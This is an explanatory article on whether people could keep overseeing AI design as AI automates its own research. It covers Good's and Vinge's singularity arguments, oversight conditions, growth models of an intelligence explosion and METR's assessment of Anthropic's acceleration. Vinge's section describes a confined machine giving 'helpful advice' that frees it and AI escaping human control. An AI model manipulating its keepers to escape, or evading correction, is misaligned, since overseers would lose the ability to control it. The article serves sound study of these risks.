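# Whether people could still oversee AI design after a technological singularity, and the governance responses proposed

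## What is the concern, and what does overseeing AI design involve?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven technical progress is too fast for people to predict or direct. The usual scenario involves artificial intelligence (AI). People now design AI systems with growing help from the systems themselves. If machines took over that work, each generation could design the next, and the field might advance too fast for the engineers, executives and officials responsible for it to follow. This concern dates from the first years of electronic computing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces one version to 1951, when the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

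### Good's argument

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the argument its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", by which he meant a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His reasoning can be set out in steps:

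1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore the machine would be better than its own designers at the work that produced it, and could design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so on.
5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

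The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that step 4 is only implicit in Good's text. The last step is the doubtful one. Improvements can continue without leading to an explosion if each is smaller than the one before or takes longer to find. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that the series might stop because machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

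The 1962 essay also describes more concretely how this might start. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then make major advances every month, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed the date would be 1978. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, he added that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would devise. That remark comes closest to the present concern, because people who cannot guess the principles of a design would struggle to judge it.

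Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage often leave the condition off. The condition matters because it means people would have to learn from the machine how to control it, and so would depend on the system they were overseeing for the means of overseeing it. In 1962 Good had hoped for a single machine under United Nations control, but Barrat found biographical notes from 1998 in which he had turned pessimistic. He now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence, because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

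### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge extended the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had wrongly thought it more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century; the period Vinge gave has not yet ended. Once such an intelligence drove progress, Vinge reasoned, it would create still greater intelligences over shorter and shorter times. He compared this to the difference between animals, which adapt at roughly the pace of natural selection, and people, who can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials far faster again would be comparably far ahead of people. He chose the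 word "singularity" because existing models of the world would stop working at that point, and he described the change, from the human point of view, as a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also expected the obvious remedies to fail. Laws against building such machines would fail because automation offers such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else built them first. Physical confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years, by its own clock, to devise "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors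 would prefer a more capable one.

The objections to laws and built-in rules depend on competition between people, so they hold only to the extent that rivals cannot agree. The objection to confinement depends on the machine's speed advantage over people, which Vinge assumed and did not derive. He acknowledged that he could offer only analogies for the period after the singularity. He also described a way the singularity might not happen, in which hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. He granted that people, as the initiators, have some freedom to set the starting conditions.

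One way to measure how far human engineers would fall behind machines is to estimate how long they would need, unaided, to reach what the machines had already designed. On extreme assumptions, the answer is centuries. The engineer Eric Drexler made a related calculation in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He compared the speed of electronic switches and signals with that of nerve cells and concluded that a brain-like electronic device might think about a million times faster than a brain. Such a device would do a human engineer's yearly design work in ten seconds. At that rate it would do 360 years of work in an hour, which Drexler described as the work of centuries. He called the comparison of speeds crude, and the device he had in mind was a product of molecular manufacturing that did not exist. The calculation also measures working time, not differences in knowledge, and 360 years of routine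 design might not put human engineers very far behind in what they know. Some of the work would also have to wait for experiments, although Drexler expected those to go quickly too.

### Which kind of runaway the concern requires

Writers often use "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" as if they meant the same thing. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Authors differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Ord uses it for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases in which the gains quickly taper off. An intelligence explosion is a sharp AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement may or may not produce one.

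Ord uses "singularity" in the mathematical sense of a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability climbs to infinity at a finite date. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and he shows that very fast growth does not require it. If the capability A of AI systems improves at a rate equal to A log A, it grows as a double exponential of time, A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting level. A then eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date.

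If a technological singularity is a point after which people cannot direct technical progress, as defined above, then by definition nobody oversees AI design afterwards. The open question is whether recursive self-improvement would bring AI design to that point. An intelligence explosion is the most dramatic way it could. A slower process might also do so if the people in charge reacted even more slowly, so the concern about oversight does not depend on progress approaching an asymptote.

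Relative speed is therefore the thing to watch. Ord's reason for calling recursive self-improvement potentially very dangerous is that it could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, to deliberation inside the company, and to society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between one released model and the next would also take away the chance to learn from the harms of systems of middling power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the same relation as a "capability–control gap",

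G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time t and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki are careful about what follows. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. The formula is shorthand for a comparison that somebody has to make case by case, and for that it helps to know what the work consists of.

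### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The details of training vary between companies and many are secret, but the broad stages are widely known.

Staff begin by gathering text, code, images and other data from the web, publishers and paid contributors, and they often add material generated by earlier models. People choose the sources and write the rules for discarding duplicates and junk. Software then applies the rules, because no team could read all the material.

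Before and during the main training run, researchers also train small models with different designs, data mixtures and settings and compare the results, because a full-sized run costs too much to repeat often. Much of their skill lies in deciding which ideas to try, which results to trust at a larger scale, and how to divide the company's compute, meaning the hardware and processing time for training, testing and running AI systems.

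In the main training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a vast number of numerical parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. People decide when to start, watch for faults, and can return to an earlier saved version. Nobody sets the parameters by hand or can explain in detail why the finished model behaves as it does, whether or not machines do any of the research. The developer then trains the model further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people or automatic graders score highly, with people deciding what to reward.

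Testers then measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Company leaders decide which tests count and what result would hold the model back. By this time, staff are often already using the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. Development becomes recursive at this stage, because the model can write code and run experiments for its successor. Somebody has to decide which systems the model may access and who checks its work. At release, leaders decide who gets access and under what safeguards. They can later withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not one whose parameters the public has downloaded.

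AI already helps with several of these stages. When it writes code to a researcher's plan, the researcher still makes most of the decisions. That changes when AI also chooses the experiments, judges the results and decides what the next model should be, and a person only approves the outcome at the end or does not review it at all.

### Four conditions of oversight

Overseeing AI design requires sight of what is being built, enough understanding to judge it, the authority to change or stop it, and enough time to do so. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had worked out much of this before Good wrote. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that the power to change a machine's course is useless to people who don't know that they should change it. He compared them to patients with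 ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. For AI design, sight means access to the models, experimental records and plans, including those a company has not made public.

A person can have every record of a machine's design and still not understand it. Wiener gave the example of a checkers program that, after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, could beat the man who had written it. He conceded that people might in principle comprehend any machine they build, sooner or later, but argued that "later" could mean years or generations, and that criticism of a machine may be useless by the time anyone is able to make it. This claim is more modest than Vinge's and harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on a superhuman mind. Similarly, Good suggested in a note to the 1962 essay that people would tend to say a machine had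 made a "judgement" when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

Authority can be formal or practical. Formal authority is the right to give an order, such as to cancel a training run or forbid a release. Practical authority is the ability to make the order take effect, which requires working controls and, if the system is capable enough, its compliance. Good's condition of docility concerns practical authority. So does Wiener's remark that the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman master must often have ruled him, although the master's legal rights were never in doubt.

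Wiener described two cases in which people respond too late. In the first, a driver sees a wall, knows what it is and has a brake, but still doesn't react in time. In the second, which he imagined, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before the owner learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The conditions partly depend on each other. A board that does not understand a model can still refuse to release it, so stopping a model outright takes less understanding than correcting it well. People with the authority to order a pause can also use it to gain time, if they see the need early enough.

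### Who the overseers are

Several groups oversee AI design, and they differ in what they can see, how well they understand it, and whether they can intervene. A company's engineers and researchers see the most and usually understand the most, but few of them can stop a release. Company leaders and boards can stop one, but they rely largely on what the engineers tell them. Outside auditors may have the expertise to judge a model, but they see only what the company shows them and can only publish or report what they find. Regulators have whatever powers the law gives them, and legislators can change the law, but both are far removed from the design work, and legislators are especially slow to act.

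Overseeing AI design requires information about the work, an understanding of it, the authority to stop it, and enough time to act, and an overseer can have some of these without the others. Suppose that a company's AI systems begin to produce a new training method every day. The engineers still have complete logs, but after a few weeks they can no longer explain why the newest methods succeed. The board, which never understood much of the work, can still halt the project that afternoon if somebody gives it a reason to. An auditor with better tools for examining models might understand one of the methods more fully than the engineers do, but have no authority to halt anything. The regulator still has its legal powers, but the report it receives three months later describes a model the company has already replaced, so it is too late to act.

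In that example, somebody still meets each of the four conditions, but oversight may still fail. The auditor's understanding helps only if it reaches the board, or a regulator able to act at once, while the method is still in use. The combined capacity to control AI that Sienicki and Sienicki describe therefore depends on how quickly the people who see a problem can reach those able to judge it, and on whether either group can get an order from somebody with the power to give one. It is not simply the sum of what each person can do.

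## How far behind could human engineers fall, and how fast?

The time overseers would have depends on how much AI research speeds up once machines do most of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence and concluded that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The paper's more than twenty authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers that are trying to automate AI research.

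If it did, they warn, AI capabilities could outgrow society's ability to adapt, people could lose control of the systems, and a company or government with a lead could escape the checks others now place on it. They want governments to study automated research, prepare ways to constrain it and plan for its effects. The urgency depends on how fast the process moves, which they estimate with a simple model.

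### The feedback loop

The loop begins when a developer has a model that can do research tasks as well as a human expert. The company can run many copies of it on chips it already owns, so its research workforce grows as soon as the model is ready. The larger workforce finds better training methods, better data and more efficient code, which the company uses to build a model that is more capable, cheaper to run, or both. Replacing the old model with the new one enlarges the effective workforce again, and the cycle repeats.

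Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because this cycle can be short. Developers can use a better model almost at once, but a better chip design takes years to put into use because it depends on factories and data centres. Older technologies have similar loops, since better chips run better chip-design software, but people still did much of the work. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance would speed up a larger share of the work behind the next one.

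The workforce at frontier AI developers could first jump from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues treat that amount as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. Output might also grow less than the number of workers, because millions of copies of one model might often try the same ideas.

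### Returns to research effort

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, a constant rate of progress has required more and more researchers. The returns to research effort, r, measure how much a growing workforce improves software as further improvements get harder to find. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality eventually doubles each time the research workforce doubles.

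Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the quality of the software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the larger workforce is just big enough to produce the next doubling in the same time as the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress fades. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Chan and colleagues write this as

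dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ,

where A is software quality and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ expresses how much extra labour helps at any one time, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, they assume, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases with A only if λ is greater than β. Since r = λ/β, that is the same as saying that r must be greater than 1.

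Chan and colleagues take r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times faster than today, and a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months are counted from full automation, which has not happened, and hold only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

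The data behind r are weak. Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent credible intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so the intervals for two of the three subfields include values at which progress fades. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years in which compute was growing fast, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case r is too high. But most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make r too low. Economists have tested equations of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations hold at the rates an intelligence explosion would involve.

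The average value of λ, 1.40, is also odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they produce at any one time. The economic models that Ord reviews set λ at 1 or less, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r, the ratio of λ to β, is 0.99 and progress no longer accelerates. If β falls as well, so that r stays at about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up still comes but takes about 23 months, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which is now smaller.

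### The gap in years of progress

Drexler's figure of 360 years of design work in an hour came from the speed of electronic switches. Starting from the pace of AI research gives smaller and more useful numbers. Let s(t) be the pace of machine research after t years, as a multiple of today's pace, and suppose that human engineers working unaided would continue at today's pace. After t years they are behind by

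D(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (s(u) − 1) du

years of work. If s is constant, this is (s − 1)t. Machines that work at twice today's pace do two years' work in a year, so the engineers fall one year further behind each year, and a gap of a century takes a century to open. At ten times today's pace the gap grows by nine years annually and reaches a century in about 11 years. If the pace starts at today's level and grows tenfold every 1.5 years, then s(t) = 10^(t/1.5) and

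D(t) = (1.5/ln 10)(10^(t/1.5) − 1) − t,

which reaches 100 after about 3.3 years.

| Pace of machine research | Gap after one year | Time to a ten-year gap | Time to a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, twice today's | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| Steady, ten times today's | 9 years | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| Starts at today's, grows tenfold every 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

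The case in which the pace keeps growing uses the rate from Chan and colleagues but extends it past the point where their calculation stops. In their model, nine doublings take 17 months instead of the roughly 40 they would take at today's pace, so the machines are only about two years ahead when research reaches ten times its present speed. After that, the model becomes far more extreme than the table, because the doublings keep getting shorter and infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Taken literally, this means the gap grows without limit by then. Chan and colleagues say the equations break down in this limit, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

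A century's gap also requires that a century's worth of progress remain to be discovered. If software alone doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, a hundred years would bring about 267 doublings, a improvement of roughly 10^80 times. A training run that much more efficient would need less than one calculation, so the doublings must end long before then, or progress must come to mean something other than efficiency. Ten years at the same pace would improve efficiency about a hundred million times, which is enormous but less obviously impossible. Gaps of a few years therefore deserve more attention than a gap of a century. They would also open first, while people might still be able to respond.

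D(t) measures how long people would need to make the discoveries themselves, but learning a result usually takes less time than finding it. Engineers two years behind might catch up within months if the machines' methods were easy to follow. If the company delayed each new design until the engineers had caught up, human review would limit the pace of development.

### What could slow the loop

The estimates of r include the diminishing returns seen in historical data, but not ceilings on improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, a figure AI can at most double. They expect AI to help most where people can check an improvement cheaply, as with such code, and less with a model's basic architecture, which is expensive to test. Progress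 could speed up for a while and then slow down, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, and say nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

Compute for experiments is a more serious obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would have little compute for experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for experimental compute, using variation in their prices. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data to mean that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. More efficient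 algorithms would not remove this limit, because they improve experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments may be poor guides to what works at the largest scale, but researchers already make useful predictions from very small ones, and a larger workforce might learn to make better predictions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimate inconclusive. They want developers to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

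Training compute could also limit progress, because many of the best algorithmic improvements of recent years help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which further gains require more chips. If reality is anywhere near this, a software loop on a fixed stock of hardware would soon stall, however many AI researchers a company could run. Better AI can also earn the money to buy more chips, but that loop is slower, and local opposition has begun to interfere with it, leading to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

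A shortage of data could also slow AI progress. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. The same method suits much of AI research, because an AI system can change some code, run it and measure the result. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow experiment with living material. AI design could therefore accelerate while other abilities lag, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration and consider more likely in the near term than a broad one. This would limit the effect on the economy, but it would be enough to leave the engineers behind, since AI design is the work they have to follow.

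Some research tasks may resist automation and so limit how fast research as a whole can advance. Suppose training depends on two processes whose compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and AI can improve only the second. If both initially need the same amount of compute, reducing the second's requirement to zero only doubles A. Chan and colleagues respond with a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and others, in which growth can still explode if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. This result shows only that such tasks need not prevent an explosion. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they matter.

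A large training run can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' model, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, so several doublings would have to happen during a single run. A developer can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the run. Chan and colleagues do not know how much time either will save.

### Why growth may be fast without running away

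Ord's main addition is to treat this delay as a central quantity. He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". Models like the one above treat improvement as continuous, as though each small advance immediately helped produce the next. In practice, improvements arrive in steps. If every step takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability cannot reach infinity by a given date, however large each step is. That would require the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite time.

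Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems doing the research take two years to double the speed of computers. Since they run on those computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, which gives infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to shrink without limit. A new way of making chips can take decades, and a better main training run takes months. A change to the software around a model may take seconds, but it affects only a small part of what makes the model good at research.

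He considers a different course plausible, in which growth starts at the steady exponential rate of human research and speeds up as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth continues at a new, much faster exponential rate, then levels off as the systems approach some ceiling. Because the pace does not keep growing tenfold every 1.5 years, the steady rows of the table describe the later years better than the accelerating one.

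Ord thinks even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast, because it would deliver a decade of progress each year. He also shows that a series of measurements cannot establish which course AI is on. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent would look explosive, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date. Near the threshold between fading and accelerating growth, small differences in the true values lead to very different outcomes, and the available measures of AI capability are rough.

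### How strong the feedback is now

The calculations of Chan and colleagues concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

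They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The condition then holds if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the company's research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

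They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, or about three-fifths of what the condition requires. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. The estimate assumes that this fourfold gain was spread evenly over the 16 points.

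The 9 per cent depends heavily on the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues from the amount of code Anthropic produces that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point, and the feedback would then have to be three and a half times stronger to sustain itself. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), says it would need to be five to ten times stronger. The same calculation gives a shortfall of that size if AI has made researchers about 30 to 60 per cent more productive. Much of the disagreement between Naam and Cunningham and colleagues could therefore reflect how far each believes what engineers report about their own work.

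A second method in the same paper avoids self-reports. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a number representing the value of a more capable system relative to more copies of the old one. Earlier studies imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At the upper value, running AI systems would have to take up at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At the lower value, even the whole budget would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, although nobody outside the companies knows it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Because the share is rising, they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

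Their return of 1 also fits badly with the values of r that Chan and colleagues use. The return counts both compute and labour, while r counts only labour. Chan and colleagues say that a figure for labour alone should be lower, yet Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are higher. Ho and Whitfill studied particular subfields, which may explain some of the difference, but the mismatch is another reason to distrust a precise date for a tenfold speed-up.

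Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research while staff and compute continue to grow. If each improvement leads to another g times as large, the total effect is 1/(1 − g) times that of the first improvement alone. If g is 0.6, progress would eventually settle at 2.5 times its pace without feedback. On Naam's figures, if he means the same quantity, g is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback would raise the pace by only 11 to 25 per cent.

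More recent evidence favours the larger effect. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). A doubling would correspond to a g of roughly a half, which is close to the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues and well above Naam's. But the low end of the range would still be near Naam's position, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubled pace can also arise while g is well below 1, so it does not mean that the loop has become self-sustaining. By the same formula, research with g at 0.9 could eventually run ten times faster without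 crossing that threshold, provided that the company kept adding staff and chips.

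## How much AI design do machines already do?

A doubled pace of improvement could mean that researchers are getting much more done with AI as an assistant, or that AI systems are running whole parts of the research themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on which of these is happening.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

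The main measurement is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, based on their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR says benchmark progress over the past year matched that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

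Press reports give several ranges for the result because they are reporting different things. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is the statistical uncertainty in the AECI comparison. Lorica reports 1.1 to 2.9, which is how much the estimate varies across METR's different analyses of the benchmarks. The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's overall judgement based on everything the team saw, and is the best one to use for the size of the acceleration.

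The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. This is consistent with METR's concern that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make even an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. METR confines its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" because most benchmarks consist of problems with easily checked answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

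The result depends heavily on models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace didn't change apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. They also raise the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

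METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is less sure how much of the acceleration AI caused. Its figure of about 80 per cent applies to the acceleration as of October 2026, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of the findings.

Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". If METR is right, people still do the most important parts of the design work,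 but AI helps them do it much faster.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Researchers' labour is only one input to AI progress, so speeding it up does not speed up overall progress by the same amount. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI would probably have to speed up researchers' labour about tenfold to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

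She begins with what makes a model more capable. A developer can use more training compute, or it can find better algorithms and architectures, which Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers" because they have the same effect as extra compute. The product of training compute and these multipliers is "effective compute". Since the two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g = g_C + g_M,

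where g_C is the growth rate of training compute and g_M that of the multipliers. If g doubles while g_C stays the same, g_M has to rise to g_C + 2g_M, which is 2 + g_C/g_M times its old value. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must therefore become three times as fast. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that benchmark scores rise in line with the growth of effective compute, and that METR is right about training compute.

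The next step concerns how much labour it takes to find better algorithms, given that experiments also need compute. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas relation, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs, and gives labour and experiments equal weight:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^½ K^½,

where L is research labour and K is compute for experiments. If K stays on its old course, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. That gives her a range of 4 to 9.

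Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithmic progress runs at three times its old pace for six months, researchers use up eighteen months' worth of discoveries. They then face problems they would otherwise have reached a year later, when another year of hiring would have given them a larger staff. AI has to make up for that missing staff growth as well as provide the original speed-up. After several months, she estimates that the necessary speed-up is about tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

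A tenfold speed-up of labour is a stronger effect than having ten times as many people. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, thinking, reading and talking ten times faster. She doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring more people, however many. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same measure in April 2026 to interpret Anthropic's reported fourfold gain, and considered a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time.

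The second step squares its input, so the answer is very sensitive to that input. If training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, an overall acceleration of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, requires algorithms to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to run about 2.6 times as fast. An acceleration of 3 requires factors of 5 for algorithms and 25 for labour. Both figures leave out the correction for harder problems. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, it has raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, and the same steps give a little under 7. METR's findings are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate gain to an extraordinary one, and tenfold is only a rough midpoint.

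Kwa, writing before the assessment, guessed that doubling the pace of research would take a speed-up of only about 3.5. He used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and 2^(1/0.55) is about 3.5. Cotra's equal weights would give 4, so they differ little on the importance of labour. Most of the gap between 3.5 and 10 is because Cotra counts training compute separately, so the pace of algorithmic progress has to more than double, and because she then allows for harder problems.

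Cotra finds some support in reports from Anthropic's employees. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person does not translate into the same gain for the company. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. They were less used to AI tools than Anthropic's staff are, but the experiment shows that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The estimates of 10 and 12 are close, but both are too uncertain for either to be used to confirm the other.

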